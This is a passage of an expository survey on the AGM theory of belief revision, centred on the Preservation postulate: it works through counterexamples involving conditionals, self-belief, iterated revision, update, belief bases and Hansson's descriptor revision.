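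Another of Bradley's results needs no assumption about order, but it needs conditionals inside conditionals. Nora initially accepts "if it's in A or B, then if it isn't in A, it's in B", and the corresponding conditional about A and C. She then learns that it's in A. If Preservation makes her keep both conditionals, she can deduce "if it isn't in A, it's in B" and "if it isn't in A, it's in C", which are incompatible. Bradley at first blamed Preservation, but later blamed modus ponens, the rule that q follows from p and "if p then q". Chandler suggests keeping a slightly restricted version of that rule.

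### Bradley's condition for probabilities

The name "Preservation" also belongs to a different principle, which Bradley (2000), in *A preservation condition for conditionals*, proposed for degrees of confidence:

If P(A) > 0 and P(C) = 0, then P(if A then C) = 0.

In Bradley's example, we might go to the beach but certainly won't go swimming. There then seems to be no chance that if we go to the beach, we will swim.

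Bradley's condition limits how confident someone may be in a conditional at a single time, given her confidence in its parts at that time, whereas AGM's Preservation is a rule about changing one's mind. The Ramsey test connects the two. Suppose Nora leaves A open and believes ¬C. By AGM's Preservation, she would still believe ¬C on learning A, so she wouldn't believe C. By the Ramsey test, she therefore doesn't accept "if A then C" now. Bradley's condition is a probabilistic version of this result, but someone can accept or reject it without taking a position on how beliefs should change.

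Bradley used the condition to argue against theories on which the meaning of every sentence, including conditionals, is a set of possible worlds. Suppose that neither A nor "if A then C" entails C. Then there is a world where A is true and C is false, and a world where the conditional is true and C is false. Someone who divides her confidence equally between these two worlds gives C a probability of 0 but gives A and the conditional probabilities of at least .5 each, which violates the condition. So no such theory can guarantee that the condition holds, except in a trivial language.

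Mandelkern and Khoo (2018) reply in *Against Preservation* that the condition is false. In their example, a company sells a hundred scratch tickets at a Thursday fundraiser, and 99 of them win the holder Friday off. Ginger arrives when only one ticket is left. Jim says, "If Ginger buys the last ticket, she will win." Mark thinks Jim is very likely right, although the tickets are expensive and Ginger probably won't buy one. On Friday they see Ginger at work, so she didn't win.

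To put numbers on this, suppose that Ginger had a 10% chance of buying the ticket, whether or not it was a winner.

| | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Ginger buys the ticket | .10 | about .001 |
| Ginger wins | .099 | 0 |
| The last ticket is a winner | .99 | about .989 |

In this situation, Jim's conditional seems to amount to the claim that the last ticket is a winner, so on Friday Mark should still be almost 99% confident in it. But because he gives some probability to Ginger having bought the ticket and none to her having won, Bradley's condition requires him to treat Jim's claim as certainly false.

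Mandelkern and Khoo also argue that the condition has absurd consequences on its own. If Mark's confidence in the conditional must fall to 0 when he learns that Ginger didn't win, then on Thursday he must give probability 0 to the conditional being true and Ginger not winning. The conditional then can't be more probable on Thursday than her winning, which has a probability of .099, yet it was obviously likely. Worse, anyone who learned that the conditional was true would have to become certain that Ginger would win.

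A defender of Bradley could deny the argument's assumption that conditionals have ordinary probabilities, much as Levi denies that conditionals are true or false. Mandelkern and Khoo object that people readily compare how likely conditionals and other claims are. For instance, it seems more likely that a die landed on an odd number than that, if it landed on a prime, it landed on an even number.

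They keep a weaker condition, Local Preservation, which evaluates a conditional against the information available in the context where someone asserts it. On Friday, Mark couldn't sensibly say, "If Ginger bought the last ticket, she won." But he can still think that what Jim said on Thursday was probably true, because Jim's words expressed something different in that context. As in Lindström's account, the meaning of a conditional depends on the available information. Despite the paper's title, this doesn't count against AGM's Preservation, because Mark needn't give up any belief on Friday that AGM requires him to keep.

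### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Knowing what she believes is enough to bring Nora into conflict with Preservation, even without conditionals or statements of possibility. Let p be "Greta is out", and suppose that Nora has just seen the light.

1. She has no view on p, and she is aware of this. So K contains "I don't believe p".
2. The news p is compatible with K. Greta may well be out without Nora's believing it.
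3. The colleague tells her that Greta is out. By Preservation, she still believes "I don't believe p".
4. By Success, she now believes p. If she still knows her own mind, she also believes "I believe p". Her beliefs are inconsistent, although p isn't.

Nobody thinks Nora should keep her old belief about herself. Levi's solution for statements of possibility doesn't apply here, because "I don't believe p" describes her and so is true or false. Levi himself distinguishes expressing an attitude from reporting that one has it.

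Adding dates partly helps, as it did with the book that someone had just put on the table. "At noon I didn't believe p" remains true after the colleague speaks at 12:01, so Nora can go on believing it. But she may also have believed at noon that she still wouldn't have a view at 12:01, because she didn't expect anybody to mention Greta. Nora's learning where Greta is contradicts that belief, though Greta's location itself does not. A defender of Preservation therefore has to include "the colleague tells me so" in the new information.

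Success can fail as well. Suppose the colleague says, "Greta is out, and you don't believe it yet." This is true when Nora hears it. But once she believes the first half, the second half is false, so she can't sensibly believe all of what she has just learned.

Dynamic doxastic logic, which the Swedish philosopher Krister Segerberg introduced, provides a language for such cases. In AGM, "p ∈ K" is a statement that a theorist makes about Nora, and K itself can't contain it. Segerberg added an operator B, so that Bp means "the agent believes p" and is a sentence of the same language as p. Nora can then believe ¬Bp, which we write as B¬Bp. Another operator describes changes: [\*p]q means that q holds after revision by p. Nora's situation before the colleague speaks is therefore

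¬Bp and [\*p]Bp

In words, she doesn't believe p, but she will after revising by it. These two sentences don't conflict, because one concerns her beliefs before the revision and the other her beliefs after it. The notation can also express the condition in the Ramsey test, since [\*p]Bq means that she would believe q after revising by p.

Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, works with a closely related logic, which gives each world a number for how implausible it is. The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds numbered 0. In the version of revision that Camargo favors, worlds where the news is true keep their numbers, and worlds where it is false move below all of them. (If no world then has the number 0, all the numbers drop by the same amount until one does.) Applied to Nora, it gives these numbers:

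| World | Who is in? | Number before | Number after "Greta is out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | both | 0 | 2 |
| w2 | only Greta | 0 | 2 |
| w3 | only Hugo | 0 | 0 |
| w4 | nobody | 1 | 1 |

p is false in w1 and w2, so at first ¬Bp is true. Because belief depends on the numbering as a whole, ¬Bp is true at every world in the model, and so Nora believes it. After the revision, only w3 has the number 0. Now Bp is true at every world, and she believes Bp instead. She keeps her factual belief that at least one of the two is in. The facts in each world haven't changed, but the truth of every sentence containing B now depends on the new numbers.

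AGM avoids the problem by separating the agent from the world her beliefs are about. As Camargo explains, its belief sets contain only beliefs about that world, not about the agent's own state of belief. They also leave out whatever the revision itself makes true, such as the fact that somebody told her p. Within these limits, learning something doesn't change the truth of what she believed before. When Nora hears that Greta is out, hearing it doesn't change where Greta is, but it does make Nora's sentence "I have no view about Greta" false. A rule for keeping old beliefs has to treat such sentences differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia in 2026, no AGM-style operation is yet generally recognized as dealing adequately with conditionals or statements of possibility.

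## Why is AGM still the standard against which other theories are measured?

In the July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief revision, Sven Ove Hansson calls AGM "the dominant theory" and treats it and the theories that grew out of it as the core of the subject. He does so despite having developed a rival theory. Almeida and Casals reach the same judgment in their August 2026 survey. They credit Gärdenfors and Rott's 1995 handbook chapter with setting the standard presentation, which later textbooks followed.

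Computer scientists also use AGM in knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts in a form that programs can reason with. They have adapted AGM contraction to repair ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a subject that record, for example, which diseases are infections and which drugs treat them. When an ontology contains a contradiction, someone has to decide what to delete, much as the city council did when it wanted to repeal its bridge toll for cyclists.

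AGM remains the standard partly because of its form. In *Descriptor Revision* (2017), Hansson points out that a list of sensible postulates can still permit absurd changes of belief, while a method can give the right results even though nobody can justify its steps. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson offered both methods they found plausible and a short list of postulates that exactly matched them, which set a standard for later researchers. We can now describe a new theory by the postulates it gives up. For example, a specialist who knows that Lin and Kelly's tracking theory keeps Inclusion and drops Preservation already knows a good deal about it.

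In an early dissent, *Rational Belief Revision* (1990), Doyle found standards like AGM's unnecessarily strong and thought they assumed too much about the information available to guide a revision. Doyle proposed an economic standard instead, under which a person's preferences select among the possible revisions. Spohn, by contrast, defends all the standard axioms in *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples*. Spohn's own ranking theory, which gives each world a number for how implausible it is, entails them.

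Most theories that modify AGM keep its rule for compatible news, including some that seem at first to break it.

### Learning one thing after another

A belief set alone can't always determine what someone should believe after two revisions. Suppose Nora believes that exactly one of Greta and Hugo is in the office. Her colleague Omar believes that Greta is out and has no opinion about Hugo. Both hear that Hugo is in and Greta isn't, so they now have the same beliefs about who is in. Then they hear that this report was false. It seems sensible for each of them to return to their earlier beliefs and rule out only what the report claimed. Nora would then conclude that only Greta is in, and Omar that neither is. But a rule that depends only on their current belief sets has to give them the same answer.

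In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl applied revision to a *belief state*, which contains a ranking of worlds as well as a belief set. Each revision produces a new ranking, which the person uses for the next revision. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher 2006) restates AGM's postulates for belief states. These include Vacuity, so Preservation holds at every revision.

Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates. Here K stands for the whole belief state, p for the first piece of news and q for the second.

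- C1: if q implies p, then (K\*p)\*q = K\*q. If the second piece of news includes the first, having heard the first makes no difference.
- C2: if q implies ¬p, then (K\*p)\*q = K\*q. If the second contradicts the first, it cancels the first completely.
- C3: if p ∈ K\*q, then p ∈ (K\*p)\*q. If she would believe p on learning q alone, she also believes it if she learned p first.
- C4: if ¬p ∉ K\*q, then ¬p ∉ (K\*p)\*q. If learning q alone wouldn't make her reject p, it doesn't make her reject p after she has learned p.

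Learning p doesn't change the ranking among the worlds where p is true, or the ranking among those where p is false. It also never lowers a world where p is true relative to one where p is false.

Freund and Lehmann pointed out that C2 contradicts AGM if revision depends only on the belief set, as the case of Nora and Omar illustrates. They concluded that AGM was the wrong framework for studying repeated revision. Most later researchers have instead switched from belief sets to belief states, although they disagree about what a belief state is.

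Jin and Thielscher object that the four postulates permit too much. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone sees a strange animal that looks like a bird. As it comes closer, she sees that it is red. Then an expert examines it and tells her that it isn't a bird. She should still believe that it is red, but the postulates allow her to stop believing this. The table shows two ways in which her ranking might change when she sees the color, where 1 marks the most plausible worlds.

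| Animal | Before she sees the color | After, by natural revision | After, with Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| red bird | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bird of another color | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| red, not a bird | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| another color, not a bird | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Natural revision, which left Nora switching forever between Greta and Hugo when she listened at the door, obeys all four postulates. But it raises only the most plausible worlds where the news is true, so the two kinds of animal that aren't birds remain equally plausible. When the expert rules out a bird, she no longer has an opinion about the color.

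Jin and Thielscher propose a further postulate, Independence:

If ¬p ∉ K\*q, then p ∈ (K\*p)\*q.

The condition is the same as in C4, but the conclusion is stronger. If learning q alone wouldn't make her reject p, then she keeps believing p when she learns q after p. In the example, learning only that the animal wasn't a bird would have given her no information about its color, so she must keep believing it is red.

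Even this doesn't settle what Nora should believe when Hugo phones, after a colleague has told her that Greta is out. Suppose that before either piece of news, she ranks the three worlds she leaves open equally, and ranks w4, where nobody is in, below them. With natural revision, she decides after the call that the colleague was wrong and Greta is in. With lexicographic revision, which ranks every world where the latest news is true above every world where it is false, she still believes the colleague and concludes that nobody is in. Independence allows either answer, because if she had learned only that Hugo was out, she would have concluded that Greta was in. Jin and Thielscher think lexicographic revision suits only people who have full confidence in what they hear.

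Hansson's book collects alleged counterexamples to the four postulates. Stalnaker's case against C1 has the same structure as the story of the three composers. Nora believes that the first and third of three switches are up and the second is down. If she learned that all three were in the same position, she might not know whether they were all up or all down. But if she first learns that the first two match, she still believes that the third is up. When she then learns that all three match, Preservation requires her to conclude that they are all up. C1 requires her to end up with the same beliefs in both cases, so someone who agrees with Stalnaker about the first case can't accept both C1 and Preservation. Someone who ranks worlds by how many switches Nora would be wrong about can accept both, because on that ranking she concludes in both cases that all three are up.

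In a case against C2, Nora starts with no information about a circuit, learns that its adder and multiplier both work, and later learns that the adder doesn't. C2 requires her to forget what she learned about the multiplier. If she had received the first message as two separate reports, Independence would let her keep the one about the multiplier. So, as with Carla's and Dora's simultaneous reports about the coins, the answer depends on what counts as one piece of news. Hansson suspects that people expect too much from general laws of repeated revision, and proves that a single selection function can carry out AGM contraction on every belief set without satisfying any additional laws.

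### Other logics and unrelated beliefs

Vacuity is easy to extend to other logics. Stated in terms of worlds, it requires a person to keep exactly those open worlds where the news is true, if there are any. This makes sense in any language whose sentences are true or false at worlds, even one without "or" or "not". The Levi identity is harder to extend, because in a language without "not" there may be no sentence ¬p to remove before adding p. Researchers have extended AGM's ideas to description logics, for example, which people use to write many ontologies.

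Other researchers have added protection for beliefs that have nothing to do with the news. When Hugo's call contradicts what Nora believes about the office, AGM's postulates permit her to also stop believing that her train is running. To prevent this, Rohit Parikh proposed in 1999 dividing a belief set into parts that share no vocabulary and letting the news change only the parts that share vocabulary with it. His proposal is compatible with all of AGM's postulates, so Preservation still holds.

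Relevance in this sense differs from relevance as evidence. "The eighteenth ball is black" and "the bag is red-biased" share no vocabulary, and nothing Nora believes connects them logically. Parikh's condition therefore requires her to keep her belief about the bag when she learns that the ball is black, even though this is evidence against it. A critic who rejects Preservation because of the bag example has to reject this condition too.

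### When the world has changed

Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory of *update* covers cases in which something has changed since the person formed her beliefs. In their example, a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If Nora believes this, she leaves two worlds open, one with only a book on the table and one with only a magazine.

If she learns that there was a book on the table all along, she revises. She rules out the world with only a magazine and concludes that there is no magazine. If she learns that somebody has just put a book there, she updates, which means working out how *each* open world would have changed:

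1. If there was only a book, there is still no magazine. (Perhaps the person replaced the book or added another.)
2. If there was only a magazine, there are now a book and a magazine.

She leaves both results open and no longer believes "not both". She is right to give it up, because she has no reason to think anybody removed the magazine. If she followed Preservation, she would have to infer that the magazine was never there just because someone put down a book.

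Preservation therefore fails for update when sentences are undated, but Lin's treatment of the example showed that it holds again once they have dates. Friedman and Halpern generalize this point in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, where they hold that AGM needs only sentences whose truth doesn't change over time, even if the world does. They replace each sentence p with a series of sentences of the form "p is true at time m", and show that update then comes very close to AGM revision. The only requirement it may fail to meet is comparability, which says that all possibilities can be ranked against one another. The example of the book and the magazine therefore gives no independent reason to reject Preservation, although comparability, which Lin's ranking of the composers also lacks, remains in dispute.

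Friedman and Halpern also find that update rests on a strong assumption of its own, that surprising events happened as late as possible. If Nora saw her umbrella in the stand on Monday and finds it missing on Friday, she would have to conclude that it has only just disappeared.

### Refusing the news and keeping track of reasons

In credibility-limited revision, Nora accepts only news that belongs to a set of credible sentences. If p is credible, she revises by p as AGM requires, and otherwise she keeps her beliefs as they are.

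Preservation holds in both cases, since she can't lose a belief by ignoring what she hears. Success may fail, however, and Vacuity with it. Suppose a stranger tells her that the number of coins in a jar is even. She has no opinion on this, so the claim is compatible with her beliefs, but if she has no reason to trust the stranger, she keeps K instead of moving to K+p. In a related theory, selective revision, she can accept part of a message, such as that there are coins in the jar. If the whole message is compatible with her beliefs, so is any part of it, and again she loses nothing.

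This freedom doesn't help with the main counterexamples. Nora sees the black ball herself, so she could reject the new information only by disbelieving what she sees.

A belief base contains only a person's basic beliefs, so when one of them is given up, whatever the person merely inferred from it goes too. In an example Hansson gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then says the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source reports that she did have one. Under the Recovery postulate for AGM contraction, the reader would again believe in both the son and the daughter, because the belief set also contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which followed from her having a son and which contraction left in place. A base needn't contain that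 conditional, so the reader can accept that there was a child without having an opinion about its sex.

The usual methods for revising a belief base by new information p either remove ¬p and then add p, or add p and then restore consistency. When p is consistent with the base, both methods add p and remove nothing, so Preservation holds for the base and for everything that follows from it.

AGM lacks a distinction between evidence and inductive belief, and bases don't supply it, because they record only what follows logically from what. The colors Nora has seen don't entail that the bag is biased, so if her base contains only those colors and how the bag was filled, she doesn't believe that it is biased. If she adds that belief to her base, news compatible with it can't remove it, just as in AGM.

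### Descriptor revision

Hansson's own rival theory does break the rule. *Descriptor Revision* (Hansson 2014) replaces the choice among worlds with a choice among whole belief sets. A *descriptor* is a condition on what a person believes, such as "she believes p" or "she doesn't believe q". In the ordered version of the theory, a person ranks the belief sets she could adopt, with her present one first, and moves to the highest-ranked one that meets the condition. If none does, she keeps her present one.

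Descriptor revision doesn't guarantee Preservation. Suppose Nora believes that at least one of Greta and Hugo is in, and then hears that Greta is out. The highest-ranked belief set that contains this news might be one in which she has no opinion about Hugo. She then adopts it and stops believing that anybody is in, although the news was compatible with her beliefs. She might even reverse a belief, because the theory doesn't require the new belief set to resemble the old one. But if she already believed the news, her beliefs don't change under the ordered version of the theory.

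To recover AGM from descriptor revision, Hansson has to add conditions. One is that for any news p, K+p is among the belief sets Nora could adopt. Another is that when p is compatible with K, the belief set she chooses contains everything in K. The second condition is Preservation, so descriptor revision gives no independent reason to accept it.

Hansson leaves out the Preservation principle because of examples. In one, Valentina is unsure whether her husband is faithful, but believes that he loves her. When she learns that he is unfaithful, she stops believing that he loves her. AGM allows her to give up that belief only if she had previously believed he was faithful.

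Another example challenges Inclusion and Preservation together. Nora hears that John, a neighbor she knows almost nothing about, takes a taxi home from work every day. She concludes that he is rich.

1. By Inclusion, this follows from the news and her old beliefs. So she already believed "if John goes home by taxi every day, he is rich".
2. Suppose she had instead heard that John goes home by taxi every day *and* is a driver by profession. This is compatible with her old beliefs too.
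3. By Preservation, she would have kept the conditional, and so would have concluded that he is rich.

Yet on hearing that John is a driver, Nora would have had no reason to think he was rich. A defender of AGM can deny step 2 by describing the case in more detail, as Pacuit and colleagues recommend for Stalnaker's coins. The defender might say that Nora had assumed John wasn't a driver who goes home by taxi, but that is an odd belief to attribute to someone who knew almost nothing about him.

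### Is AGM the standard only because it is convenient?

A skeptic might say that AGM owes its position to its tidy mathematics, and Hansson's book supplies some evidence for this. If somebody opens the fridge and finds no milk, then in the sphere model they choose among worlds without milk. Each world includes an answer to every question the language can express, perhaps even whether Socrates had the hiccups on his sixth birthday. If the language has infinitely many independent atomic sentences, there are infinitely many such worlds, and none has a finite description. AGM revision can also turn a belief set that has a finite description into one that doesn't. Makinson described changes to logically closed sets as "an idealized mathematical exercise", and thought that in real life people always work with bases.

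Programmers also have practical complaints. Almeida and Casals report that AGM's operations are in general co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm carries them out quickly in every case. The theory also gives little guidance on where a program should get its ranking. But a program doesn't need a ranking when the news is compatible with its beliefs, because it can just add the news. This is an advantage of Vacuity, since a theory without Preservation may need a ranking, or even probabilities, to take in such news.

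One reply to the skeptic is that only the results matter. Nobody has to think about infinitely many worlds as long as their beliefs change as if they had. Spohn also argues that many alleged counterexamples to the axioms disappear once we consider pragmatics, or what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. For instance, someone who tells Valentina that her husband is unfaithful may also be hinting that her marriage is over, which would contradict her beliefs.

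Another reply is that a simple idealization can be useful even if it has exceptions. This works well for the assumption that beliefs are closed under logical consequence. People fall short of it because they have limited time and memory, and ignoring those limits makes the logic much simpler. The exceptions to Preservation are harder to excuse this way. Nora's case doesn't depend on any human limitation, since she can calculate the probabilities for the bag perfectly, remember every draw, and still have reason to change her mind after a black ball.

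Preservation can still be a good approximation when a person's evidence is strong, as Nora's is after thirty red balls. It is a poor one for Bjorn, who often has to give up a belief about his weight when he steps on the second scale.

The usefulness of the Preservation principle depends on what someone stores. A railway database that contains only reports of when trains arrived can add each compatible report without removing anything. If it also stores conclusions, such as that a line is reliable, it needs a record of what supports them, like the one Doyle's truth maintenance system kept.
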